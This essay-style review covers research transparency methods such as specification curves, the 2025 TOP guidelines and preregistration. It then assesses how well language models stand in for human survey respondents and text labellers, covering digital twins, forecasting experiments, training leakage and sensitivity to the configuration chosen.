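A paper normally reports only a few analyses. A specification curve addresses this by showing the result under every combination of a stated set of reasonable choices, such as which outcome to use and whom to exclude. The researcher plots the estimates from smallest to largest, with marks underneath to show which choices produced each one. Many researchers call the broader approach a multiverse analysis.

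The four freedoms in Simmons and colleagues' simulation would give a curve with 72 estimates. If there were no real effect, about 5% of them, or three or four, would be significant on average. A researcher could make one of these look convincing by publishing it alone, but a reader of the curve would also see the 68 or so that were not significant.

To allow for the overlap between the estimates, the researcher can randomly shuffle the group labels, which removes any real effect, and redraw the whole curve. Repeating this many times shows how often chance alone produces a curve with as many significant results as the real one.

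*TOP 2025* (Grant, Corker and colleagues, 2026) describes the first demonstration of a multiverse analysis, which examined the effect of fertility on women's religious and political attitudes. The conclusions changed substantially with decisions such as how to define fertility and relationship status. This is good evidence that the method can expose fragile findings, but there is much less evidence on whether papers with specification curves replicate more often.

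Researchers also choose which analyses go on the curve. They can leave out an awkward analysis or add many near-copies of a favourable one, and a poor measure gets as much space as a good one. SCORE's robustness study partly avoided this problem because its independent analysts could think of options the original team had missed. This approach requires far more people than having one team loop through the analyses in code.

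### The TOP guidelines

Most of these reforms reach researchers through journals. In 2015, a group of researchers and editors published the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines, a set of standards that journals could choose from and adopt at different levels of strictness. More than 5,000 journals and organisations signed up, which committed them to reviewing their own policies against the guidelines but not to adopting them.

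Over a decade of use, people interpreted the standards differently, and raters could not reliably judge whether a journal followed them. *Consistent and precise description of research outputs could improve implementation of open science* reports that "preregistration" had come to mean different documents made at different times, sometimes without any study registration.

The 2025 revision drops the word. It has separate standards for registering a study, sharing its protocol and sharing its analysis plan, and asks researchers to say when they did each one. There are also standards for data, code, materials and the use of reporting checklists. For each of these seven practices, a journal can choose one of three policies:

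- Under "disclosed", authors say whether they did it and where to find the result. An author who has shared nothing can comply by saying so.
- Under "shared and cited", authors have to make the material public and cite it.
- Under "certified", someone independent of the authors confirms that they did it properly, for example that they registered a trial before the first participant joined.

The revision also includes two checks of the finished paper by an independent party. In the first, the checker confirms that the data and code give the reported results. In the second, the checker compares the paper with the earlier registration and plan to see whether the authors reported results selectively. The second check would have been the relevant one for Protzko and colleagues' paper, which had no arithmetic errors.

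Grant and colleagues acknowledge that standards can encourage people to comply only for show. The Center for Open Science has stopped scoring journals on the old guidelines, partly because the scores made it look as though stricter was always better. *Announcing a New Resource for Journals and Publishers* (Mellor, 2026) introduces more detailed advice for journals that want to adopt the new version. It is too early to know whether the revision will change what researchers do.

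### Costs, and research without a plan

All of this takes time. An economist may have several hypotheses, many outcomes and dozens of decisions about how to clean the data, and writing a plan that covers them all is a lot of work. Brodeur and colleagues note that this is hardest on early-career researchers and people at institutions with little money for research assistants. They don't assess whether the benefits justify the work. Certification is more demanding still because a journal has to pay or persuade someone to do it, and Grant and colleagues accept that some journals will need exceptions. Other exceptions will be necessary for legal or ethical reasons, for example when data would identify the participants.

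Researchers can also have good reasons to depart from a plan. In a long field experiment, many participants may drop out, or few may take up what the researchers offer. Someone may think of a better analysis halfway through. Forbidding researchers from publishing what they learn this way would be wasteful, so the usual advice is to depart from the plan when necessary and disclose the change. Many psychology journals expect this, but it has not become the norm in economics. One proposal in economics is to publish a short report that follows the plan as far as possible, alongside a paper that isn't bound by it.

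The objection is stronger for research without a hypothesis. Mellor says that an analysis plan may not be relevant to unplanned research, and Grant and colleagues concede that the guidelines best fit quantitative tests of general claims. I think exploratory researchers lose little as long as nobody treats a missing plan as a sign of poor work. They can still share their data and code. The harm comes when someone finds a pattern by exploring and then reports it as though they had predicted it.

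### What binds researchers and what only informs readers

A research plan binds a researcher when someone else holds it and can reject changes. Registered Reports come closest to this, because the journal approves the plan and sees the final paper. A detailed pre-analysis plan is less binding, because the researcher can depart from it and hope that nobody compares it with the paper, and a vague registration is hardly binding.

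Shared data, shared code and specification curves do not restrict how researchers analyse their data. They help readers with enough time and skill to use them, but those readers still depend on the researchers to include everything. If a team measured six outcomes and uploaded four, the dataset will still look complete.

A claim to have followed a rule is weak evidence until someone checks it. From January 2018, the American Economic Association's journals required authors of field experiments to register them, but only 35% of the test results that Brodeur and colleagues collected from these journals came from experiments registered before the trial ended. Some of the other results may come from papers that predate the rule, but researchers could also comply by registering after they had finished. Pre-analysis plans might similarly become less useful if they were required. Brodeur and colleagues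 warn that the association between plans and credible results may not hold under a mandate, because most researchers who write plans now do so by choice.

Any advance commitment must also be made before the researcher sees the data. In a trial, an outsider can check this by comparing the registration date with the date the first participant joined. Checking is harder when the data already exist, because the researcher may have looked at them, and harder still when a researcher can generate an entire simulated sample in minutes before registering.

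## Language models as stand-ins for participants: the first claims and the tests against human data

In 2022, researchers at Brigham Young University gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, short biographies of real American survey respondents and had it answer questions in their place. Argyle, Busby and colleagues published the results in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They argued that because a language model's training text comes from many kinds of people, its output can reflect many sets of opinions rather than one. A prompt that describes a devout 60-year-old Republican should therefore bring out the answers that such people tend to give. They called this property "algorithmic fidelity", meaning that ideas, attitudes and social background are related in the model's output as they are in the human group it imitates.

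"Out of One, Many" (Argyle et al., 2023) compared GPT-3's output with human data in three ways. In the first, GPT-3 listed words to describe Democrats and Republicans, and human raters could hardly tell its lists from lists written by people. In the second, it predicted how respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, had voted in 2012, 2016 and 2020. Its predictions matched respondents' own answers more than four times out of five, even for 2020, which came after its training data ended. In the third, the relationships between answers about subjects such as religion, party and interest in politics mostly matched those in the human data.

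The vote comparison was an easier test than it looks because the biographies included each respondent's party. About nine in ten American partisans vote for their own party's candidate, so simply predicting a party-line vote would have been roughly as accurate for them. A later reanalysis also tested how much the results depend on the configuration.

Horton, an economist, made a more modest claim in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), that economists could use a model to explore a question cheaply before running the real experiment. Economists already reason about an imaginary, perfectly rational person, *homo economicus*, and Horton proposed adding "homo silicus", a simulated person they could question. In one test, a shop raises the price of snow shovels after a storm, and the model judges whether this is fair. Horton varied the size of the increase and the politics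 of the persona, and conservative personas were more tolerant of the higher price.

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) simulated whole samples by changing the participants' names. They repeated four classic experiments: a bargaining game in which one player can reject an unfair split, a test of confusing sentences, Milgram's study of obedience, and a test of the "wisdom of crowds", in which many poor guesses average out to a good one. The first three gave results similar to those from people. In the fourth, people's guesses about obscure quantities vary widely, but the newer models repeatedly gave the exact melting point of aluminium.

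All of these were demonstrations on a few tasks, many of them famous. Milgram's results are widely covered in psychology textbooks, and *Simulating Public Opinion* notes that Aher and colleagues warned about contamination from the training data.

### Forecasting 70 survey experiments

Much larger tests followed. For *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (*Nature*, 2026), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues compiled an archive of 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, covering 469 experimental effects and 119,330 participants. They gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical American, the message or scenario from one of the experimental conditions, and the outcome question, then compared the simulated effects with the real ones.

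The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects. An earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reports a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects in a slightly different version of the archive, which would account for about 72% of the variation in the real effects. Human forecasters did no better. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data.

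The predicted effect sizes were much less accurate. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, writes in a commentary on the *Nature* paper that they were around twice as big as the real ones. Halving every prediction would help with these 70 experiments, but a researcher studying a new topic can't know the right divisor without data from people.

Hewitt and colleagues also tested language-model predictions on 15 megastudies, in which researchers test many interventions against the same outcome at once. Across 606 effects, the correlations were lower than in the main archive, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. One likely reason is that the interventions in a megastudy, such as twenty decent messages about vaccination, tend to have similar effects, which makes them harder to rank.

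Researchers can use a forecast of this quality to try out materials before paying for a sample, or to choose which of many messages to test. As Bickley reports, combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, so the two must make partly different mistakes.

Other forecasting results are less consistent. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a project in which GPT-4 chose between possible outcomes of several hundred published field experiments. The model chose correctly about 78% of the time overall, but did worse on studies about gender and on those conducted outside Western countries.

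### Significant results where people showed none

In *A large-scale replication of scenario-based experiments in psychology and management*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) had language models take part in 156 published experiments and checked whether each simulated result was significant in the same direction as the original. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced a significant effect up to 83% of the time when the original researchers had found none.

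The second figure greatly weakens the first. If a model gives a significant result about 80% of the time whether or not people show an effect, its significant results are almost no evidence that an effect exists. The direction of the model's effects may still be informative, as in Hewitt and colleagues' archive. Some of the original null results may have come from studies too small to detect a real effect, but that seems unlikely to explain such a high rate.

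One cause is that simulated answers vary too little. Suppose two groups of 200 people rate a product from 1 to 7. Their averages differ by 0.1, and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 1.5. Cohen's d is then about 0.07, and p is about 0.5. If a language model produces the same averages with a standard deviation of only 0.5, d rises to 0.2 and p falls to just under 0.05, so the difference becomes statistically significant by the usual threshold.

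Interactions were harder to recover than main effects. An interaction is an effect whose size depends on something else, as when a message persuades men more than women. In an earlier version with 154 experiments and GPT-4 alone, the model recovered 76% of main effects but only 47% of interactions, according to *The AI interviewer*. Many theories in psychology are about interactions, so a researcher who used simulation to choose between theories would often be relying on the effects it recovers less reliably.

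### Twins of real people

Researchers use digital twins to try to fix the lack of variety, giving the model much more information about each person. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed more than 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The twins answered the General Social Survey with a "normalised accuracy" of 85%.

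The 85% figure is the twins' accuracy relative to how consistently participants repeated their own answers. Park and colleagues surveyed their participants again two weeks later, and participants matched their earlier answers about 81% of the time. The twins matched those earlier answers about 69% of the time, and 69 divided by 81 is 0.85.

The adjustment is reasonable, because a twin can't be expected to predict a careless click. But a twin's accuracy can exceed the person's own consistency. Someone who chooses "yes" nine times out of ten will match their own earlier answer 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a twin that always answers "yes" will match it 90% of the time, which gives the twin a normalised accuracy of about 110%.

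Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, also object that Park and colleagues' data are not public and that outsiders don't know how closely the interviews overlapped with the survey questions. If someone explains their views on abortion to an interviewer, a model needs little understanding of them to predict their answer to a survey question about it. The Twin-2K-500 twins that Toubia and colleagues built had reached a similar normalised accuracy of 88% on answers held back from the model. However, nobody had compared them with simpler personas, and they reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in people.

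Peng and colleagues therefore invited the people whose answers make up the Twin-2K-500 dataset to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them joined at least one. The studies covered subjects such as misinformation, privacy, hiring algorithms and luxury goods. The researchers preregistered 164 outcomes and the basic measures of performance, but not the later analyses of what caused the twins' errors. Each twin was GPT-4.1 with one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions pasted into the prompt, about 128,000 characters. It then received the same new questions as that person.

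The researchers scored accuracy as 1 minus the difference between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the range of the scale. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. They also measured the correlation across people, which shows whether the twins of people with high scores tend to have high scores too.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
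|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing (language model only) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 75% is only 12 percentage points above the 63% for random answers in the same table. Adding hundreds of answers about someone's personality, intelligence and finances to their age, sex, party and so on barely improves accuracy. Guessing the midpoint every time would also give 75% if people's answers were spread evenly along a continuous scale.

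The extra information did improve the correlation. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Twins given only their demographics might both answer 3, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is one point off, but the full twins rank the two people correctly. Full twins might therefore help identify which customers are more likely to buy something, though a correlation of 0.2 is a weak basis even for that.

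The twins' average answers were not very close to the human ones either, differing by 0.35 standard deviations across outcomes. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking a random sample of ten people would produce about as much error.

People are hard to predict, even with real data on the same questions. The researchers trained a conventional machine-learning program on the answers of up to 650 participants to each question, and the correlation between its predictions and the remaining participants' answers stayed below 0.29. The twins had seen no answers to the new questions, yet they did as well as this program did when trained on about 180 participants, so the language model does capture some of the differences between people. Much of the shortfall is probably because the 500 questions don't contain enough information to predict a person's answers to new ones.

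### Poll questions

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center published its own test of digital twins. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

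A model can produce both distortions by giving each persona its group's most typical answer. If 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy, such a model will report 100% support among Democrats and 0% among Republicans. Disagreement within each party disappears, and the gap between the parties grows from 20 points to 100. On a question where the majority in every group gives the same answer, the model will make the public look unanimous. Peng and colleagues found signs of similar distortions. The standard deviation of the twins' answers was too small for 154 of the 164 outcomes, and the full twins were closer to personas with only demographic information than to the people they were supposed to represent.

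Earlier work had found that accurate averages can hide this sort of problem. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to simulate respondents to the American National Election Studies. The synthetic opinions looked remarkably similar to the real ones at the coarsest level. But the simulated data did worse when the researchers estimated how feelings towards various groups depended on age, race, party and other attributes, which political scientists usually want to know.

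Accuracy also depends on the subject of the poll. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that a system called THESEUS came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. Verasight, which published the study, sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the answer, but the pattern makes sense because pollsters ask about presidential approval constantly, and anyone who has read last month's polls can come close to this month's results.

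The tests differ on which groups the models represent badly. Bickley reports that in Hewitt and colleagues' archive, accuracy was higher for white and Republican samples. Pew's twins also did worse for Black adults, but they did worse for Republicans as well. Peng and colleagues found higher accuracy for people with more education, more income and moderate political views. The results for Republicans may conflict because the tasks differed. A model can misjudge how many Republicans support something and still predict how much a message will influence them.

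### Four different targets

The same distinction explains much of the gap between the favourable findings on forecasting experiments and the unfavourable ones on polls. In an experiment, an error that affects both groups equally disappears when the researcher subtracts one average from the other. In the 2014 welfare experiment, 19% answered "too little" for "welfare" and 62% for "assistance to the poor". A simulation that gave 34% and 77% would be misleading as a poll, since both numbers are 15 points too high, but it would get the 43-point effect exactly right.

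Ranking effects is also easier than matching their size. If three messages raise support by 1, 2 and 4 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is perfect. A campaign could use these predictions to choose the best message, but a researcher who used them to set a sample size would recruit too few participants, because the sample needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size. Planning for twice the true effect means recruiting a quarter of the people needed, which would reduce a study's power from the intended 80% to about 29%.

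A simulated sample can match the average of human responses without matching their distribution. If half of the public rates a politician 1 out of 7 and the other half rates them 7, a simulated sample in which everyone answers 4 has the correct average but shows no polarisation.

Predicting individuals is harder still. If a set of twins reproduced the human distribution perfectly and someone then randomly reassigned the twins to different people, the average and the spread would not change, but the correlation between people and their twins would fall to about zero. This would not matter for a poll, but it would matter a great deal for a company that wants a twin to negotiate or choose products on someone's behalf.

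Even correlations can measure different things. Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation than Peng and colleagues, but they calculated it across questions for each person. Almost everyone worries more about cancer than about hiccups, so a model that reproduces this pattern will give answers that correlate well with anyone's across a list of ailments, even without any information about that person. Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation across people for each question, which removes this advantage.

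A claim that a model is "85% accurate" or "correlates at 0.85" is of little use unless readers know whether the model was predicting individual answers, the distribution of answers, or experimental effects. A model that predicted every individual's answers perfectly in every condition would also get the distributions and effects right, but a model that forecasts effects well may still predict distributions and individual answers poorly.

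### When a copied result looks like a replication

Training leakage can inflate all of these scores. Suppose a small study reports, by chance, an effect that does not exist. The paper gets attention, and summaries of it end up in a model's training data. A researcher later simulates the experiment, and the model gives the published answer. Because the model is repeating the original study, the match adds no independent evidence for the effect, even though it looks like a replication.

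Peng and colleagues were well placed to look for leakage because they used both famous and new experiments. For example, the twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with whatever option one already has, in a classic version of the experiment but not in a new one. Peng and colleagues think leakage is the probable reason. More generally, the twins tended to follow the literature when it made a clear prediction. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, since classic and new experiments may also differ in other ways, such as how obvious their purpose is.

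This could also produce errors in the opposite direction. Twins often correctly answered factual questions that their human counterparts could not, and gave more rational answers. A model trained on descriptions of a bias may display it when a prompt resembles the textbook scenario and avoid it everywhere else. A researcher who tested only famous experiments would then conclude that simulated people are as irrational as real ones.

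Hewitt and colleagues' unpublished studies are the best evidence that leakage does not fully explain GPT-4's accuracy. GPT-4 could not have memorised results that nobody had posted before its training cutoff, and it predicted them at least as well as published results. Its training data could still have included similar experiments, but human experts also use earlier findings to predict new ones. That approach may work only when the new study resembles the earlier ones. The check also has to be repeated for every model, because a newer model's training data may include studies that an older model's did not. Econometricians have since stated formally what researchers must assume to rule out leakage.

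### Published studies as the standard

Checking a simulation against published findings assumes that those findings are right, which the replication crisis gives plenty of reason to doubt. Suppose that only 50 of 100 published effects are real, which is close to SCORE's replication rate. A model that recovers 80 of the 100 must have recovered at least 30 that are not real. A more accurate model, which answered as people do, would recover about 50 and appear much worse.

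The experiments that Cui and colleagues chose have the same problem, though perhaps not at SCORE's rate. It also affects effect sizes. Selection for significance tends to inflate published estimates, so a simulated effect that is larger than the published one probably exceeds the true effect by even more.

Noise in the human data can also make a good model look worse than it is. If the true effects in a set of experiments have a standard deviation of 0.10, and the sampling error in the human estimates has a standard deviation of 0.05, true differences account for 80% of the variance in the estimates (0.01 / 0.0125). A model that predicted every true effect perfectly would then correlate with the estimates at only 0.89, the square root of 0.8. Correlations of 0.85 or 0.90 may therefore leave little room for improvement, at least in ranking the effects.

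Hewitt and colleagues reduced these problems by using preregistered experiments on large, representative samples, including some studies that had never been published. Peng and colleagues went further and collected new human answers after gathering the data used to build the digital twins. The twins did worse in this test, partly because the answers were harder to predict and partly because neither the journals nor the training data had shaped the benchmark.

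### Better models, and an objection they might not answer

Anthis and colleagues argue in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) that researchers can overcome these problems, of which they list five: too little diversity, systematic bias, sycophancy (telling users what they seem to want to hear), "alienness" (human-looking answers produced by a very unhuman process) and poor generalisation to new situations. In the meantime, they would use simulations for pilot studies and exploration. In Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico*, a news feature on this work, Anthis suggests that another year of research could bring substantial improvements if other researchers join the effort.

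In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues further trained a language model on 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. Its predictions for studies it had never seen were 36% closer to the human distributions. This addresses one of the likely causes of the distortions, since ordinary models are trained to be helpful assistants and are not rewarded for being as ill-informed or inconsistent as the public.

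Other evidence is less encouraging. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, several temperatures, and Centaur, a model other researchers had trained on psychology experiments. Their highest correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 at temperature zero. Morris and colleagues also found that newer models and more data did not help, and Pew's poor results came more than a year after the Stanford feature. Better general ability may even make some errors worse, because the more information a model can produce, the more it must leave out when simulating an uninformed person. Specialised training seems more promising than waiting for the next general model.

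The psychologist Molly Crockett and the anthropologist Lisa Messeri raise an objection that would apply even if the models were accurate. In *Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research* (2024), they warn that scientists who rely on AI may come to believe they understand more than they do. A model can predict that one message will work better than another without anybody learning why. In a later article on what they call "AI surrogates", they add that simulation may narrow what scientists study. Language models can answer questionnaires, so researchers who depend on them will favour topics that suit a questionnaire over, for example, how people behave with their families or in a crowd. The findings would seem to apply to everyone because the personas cover every demographic group, even though no member of those groups took part.

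This is partly an objection to existing social science. Psychologists relied on questionnaires and convenience samples long before language models, and a survey experiment on real people can also predict behaviour without explaining it. But the objection does identify a drawback that none of the accuracy tests can measure, because they all use questions that a language model can answer.

There is less disagreement about some uses than about others. If a researcher simulates responses to ten messages, picks three and tests those on people, the human experiment will reveal a bad prediction, and the main risk is that the best message was among the seven discarded. A company that publishes simulated answers as public opinion has no human results to reveal its errors.

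The Pew Research Center accepts that AI may in time imitate people's answers more accurately, but says that the point of polling is to ask real people what they think. Besides this democratic reason to keep asking people, there is a practical one. Opinions change after a war, a scandal or a rise in prices, and a model's accuracy on last year's questions can't show whether its answers reflect the change.

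## How the setup of a simulation changes its result

Published accuracy figures for simulated respondents usually come from one or a few configurations. Another researcher could reasonably have chosen a different model, temperature or prompt, so we need to know how much the figures depend on those choices. Cummins tested this by simulating the same people under many configurations, first for a new question and then for part of Argyle and colleagues' work.

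The main choices are the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the persona details, and whether the questions go into one call or several. Cummins lists others that get less attention:

- Two further settings limit which tokens the software can draw. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to p.
- The prompt can contain just the questions, or also explain what the questionnaire measures and how people usually score on it.
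- The researcher can make one call for each simulated person, or several with different settings or models.
- The researcher can use the model's scores as they are or rescale them to fit a known human distribution.

The list is incomplete, and there is almost no limit to how a researcher could word the prompt.

### One correlation, 252 configurations

The 85 people in Cummins's first study had completed two questionnaires. One measures "belief in a just world" with six statements saying that people get what they deserve. In the other, people rate their gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans from 1 to 10, and the score is the difference between the two ratings. Social psychologists have studied how racial bias relates to just-world beliefs, so examining the two together is a realistic use of a silicon sample. Among the 85 people, the correlation between the two scores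 was 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.45).

The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. Depending on the configuration, a researcher could have reported a strong positive correlation between the two attitudes, no correlation, or a negative one. The average across configurations was 0.21, close to the human figure, but a researcher who ran only one configuration would not have known the average.

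The most accurate configuration used GPT-3.5 at temperature 1, with extensive demographic details and a separate call for each item. Changing only the temperature gave these results:

| Temperature | Simulated correlation (human: 0.26) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | −0.18 |

These results show no trend that a researcher could use to pick a temperature. Some of the variation is probably chance, since a correlation based on 85 simulated people would typically move by about 0.11 from one run to the next. The difference between 0.17 and 0.24 is therefore too small to interpret, and even the drop to 0.00 could be chance. The drop to −0.18 is harder to explain that way.

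Random sampling does not explain the overall spread either. At temperature zero, where there is very little randomness, 31 configurations still covered the whole range from −0.40 to 0.78. Cummins did not directly measure how much a single configuration's result varies between runs.

### Good on one criterion, poor on another

Cummins also checked whether each configuration ranked the 85 people correctly and whether it reproduced the distribution of their scores. No configuration ranked them well. The correlation between the human and simulated rankings was at best 0.40 for just-world beliefs and 0.22 for gut feelings, and it was negative for some configurations.

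Cummins compared the distributions by measuring how far the simulated scores would have to move, on average, to match the human ones. For just-world beliefs, the average distance was 19% of the scale, compared with 5% between two random halves of the human sample. For gut feelings, the corresponding figures were 7% and 3%.

Configurations that did well on one of these criteria often did poorly on another. Those that reproduced the distribution of one questionnaire were not noticeably better at reproducing that of the other. Those that ranked people more accurately on just-world beliefs tended to reproduce the correlation between the questionnaires less accurately.

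A configuration can get the right answer because two errors cancel. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026) gives an example with a population split evenly between two groups. In one group 30% agree with a statement and in the other 70% do, so 50% agree overall. A simulation puts 70% of its personas in the first group, and its agreement rates are too high in both groups, at 40% and 80%. Its overall figure is 52%, close to the true 50%. If the researcher then corrects the mix of personas, the figure rises to 60%. A researcher who judged configurations only by the overall figure would therefore keep the one with the wrong mix.

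### The human sample was noisy too

Because 85 people is a small sample, Cummins checked whether a second human sample would have done any better than the simulations. He split the 85 people at random 1,000 times and used the correlation in one half to predict the correlation in the other. The median error was 0.24, compared with 0.26 for the simulations, so half of the human sample did about as badly as a typical configuration.

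This counts in favour of silicon samples, but it also suggests that 85 people are too few to judge them by this correlation. In 99.7% of the splits, at least one configuration beat the human half. With more than 200 configurations, that would be likely even if none captured anything about the people.

The best configuration beat the human half in 89% of the splits it could be tested on. It used a small version of GPT-5, sent each questionnaire in its own call and included no demographic information. The seven best configurations included at most minimal demographic details, although a silicon sample is supposed to use such details to make the model answer like a particular kind of person.

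The top score is weak evidence that its configuration simulates people. If a prompt contains no personal details and each questionnaire goes in a separate call, nothing connects a simulated person's answers to the two questionnaires. Unless the researcher passes information between the calls, the correlation should be zero apart from chance. A chance correlation near 0.26 would still score well, because when one half of the human sample has a correlation above 0.26, the other half usually has one below it.

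### A published result under 66 configurations

In the second study, Cummins returned to Argyle and colleagues' third test, which examined whether GPT-3 could reproduce the relationships between American voters' answers. The data came from the 2016 American National Election Studies and covered eleven items, such as age, church attendance, party and vote. For each respondent, the model predicted one answer from the others. Cummins used 500 of the roughly 2,400 respondents to save money.

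The analysis uses Cramér's V, which measures how strongly two sets of categories are related, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. Cummins calculated it for every pair of items in the human data and in the simulated answers, then correlated the two lists. A high correlation means that the items most closely related among people are also the most closely related in the simulation. The correlation in the original study was 0.72.

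Cummins tried 66 configurations, varying the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the prompt style and the amount of information about each respondent. Thirteen produced too few usable answers because the models refused to guess people's gender, age or race. Among the other 53, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. Argyle and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds up under some configurations and looks weak under others.

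Refusals also affected the best result. Among configurations that returned complete answers for at least 100 of the 500 respondents, the highest correlation was 0.78, so the configuration that reached 0.84 must have done so for fewer. When Cummins left out gender, age and race, all 66 configurations were usable, but the range of correlations was even wider, from 0.01 to 0.86.

The best configuration in the second study used GPT-3.5 at temperature 1.5, with all the available information written as a short profile. In the first study, GPT-3.5 at the same temperature with full demographic details was among the worse performers, with a median error of about 0.41 in the correlation between the questionnaires. A researcher who copied the best configuration from one study could easily have got a poor result in the other.

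### Which choices matter

Other researchers have found results less sensitive to the setup, at least to small changes. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) reports that changing the wording of an instruction to answer consistently made little difference, while asking for inconsistent answers pushed agreement with the human data below zero. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) reports that the two main patterns in its results held across three prompts and two temperatures.

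These findings are compatible with Cummins's. The first test gave the models half of each person's answers, which leaves less room for the wording of the instruction to affect the results. Both tests also made only a few modest changes, whereas Cummins combined many larger ones and looked at relationships between answers, which are harder to reproduce.

Changing the temperature can shift a model's average answer as well as how varied its answers are. In the earlier welfare example, if we score "too little" as 3, "about right" as 2 and "too much" as 1, the average answer is 2.5 at temperature 1. It rises to about 2.76 at temperature 0.5 and falls to about 2.36 at 1.5, so public support for spending appears to change even though only a software setting has changed. Researchers often choose a low temperature to make their results repeatable, but *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with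 Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that lowering the temperature increased the error under every prompting method tested.

Raising the temperature does not make up for missing persona details. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026), personas with no details chose the midpoint of a five-point scale 60% of the time and never chose the second or fourth option. Information from a single questionnaire restored most of the variety found in people's answers, and no increase in temperature came close to that.

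The evidence on demographic details is mixed. Cummins found that extensive details generally helped to rank people, though the rankings were still poor. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni, 2026) found that adding details brought no clear overall gain in accuracy on US data from the World Values Survey, and often a loss. Accuracy hardly changed for most questions but fell sharply for a few questions and some underrepresented groups, which a researcher who checked only the average would probably miss.

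### Choosing on one part of the data and testing on the rest

If no configuration is best everywhere, a researcher can look for one that works for their question. Cummins borrows a standard method from machine learning. The researcher divides the human data into two parts, tries every configuration on the first (the calibration set), then tests only the best one on the second (the confirmation set). Because the confirmation set wasn't used to make the choice, a configuration that did best on the calibration set by luck should do worse on the confirmation set.

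The method failed in the first study. In the calibration half, the human correlation was 0.165 and the best configuration gave 0.169. In the confirmation half, the human correlation was 0.357 and the same configuration gave −0.02, an error of 0.381. The human correlation rose by about 0.19 between the halves and the simulated one fell by about the same amount, so the close match in the calibration half was largely luck.

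It worked in the second study. The configuration that did best in the calibration half had a correlation of 0.877 with the human pattern there and 0.804 in the confirmation half. Some decline was to be expected. Each half had 250 people, compared with about 42 in the first study, and the measure combined many relationships instead of relying on one. Cummins thinks sample size is the likely reason for the different outcomes, but does not rule out others.

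In the first study, the split prevented a researcher from reporting an error of 0.003 as evidence that the simulation worked, but it could not identify a configuration that did. Even a successful test applies only to similar people and the same kind of result, as GPT-3.5's mixed record shows.

The method also needs human answers to the question the researcher wants to simulate. Cummins asks why someone who must collect them anyway would not put the effort into collecting more. One possible answer is that the researcher has good data on some questions and wants to simulate similar ones. The test must then show that accuracy on some questions carries over to others, and randomly splitting people into groups does not show this.

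Cummins also recommends deciding in advance what the simulation has to get right and showing the results of every configuration in a specification curve.

### The same problem when models label text

Researchers also use language models to label real texts, for example by classifying a sentence in a party manifesto as economically left-wing or right-wing. This is easier to check than a simulation because people can read the same sentence. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) still found that the choice of model and prompt often changed the conclusion.

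One study repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and at least five prompts per task. It then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. Each hypothesis was tested once with human labels and again with each set of model labels, to count how often the conclusions differed.

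The best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%, barely better than the 53% expected from random labels. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels. With GPT-4o's labels, researchers would have found a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, researchers would have missed it 32% of the time and found one in the opposite direction 4% of the time.

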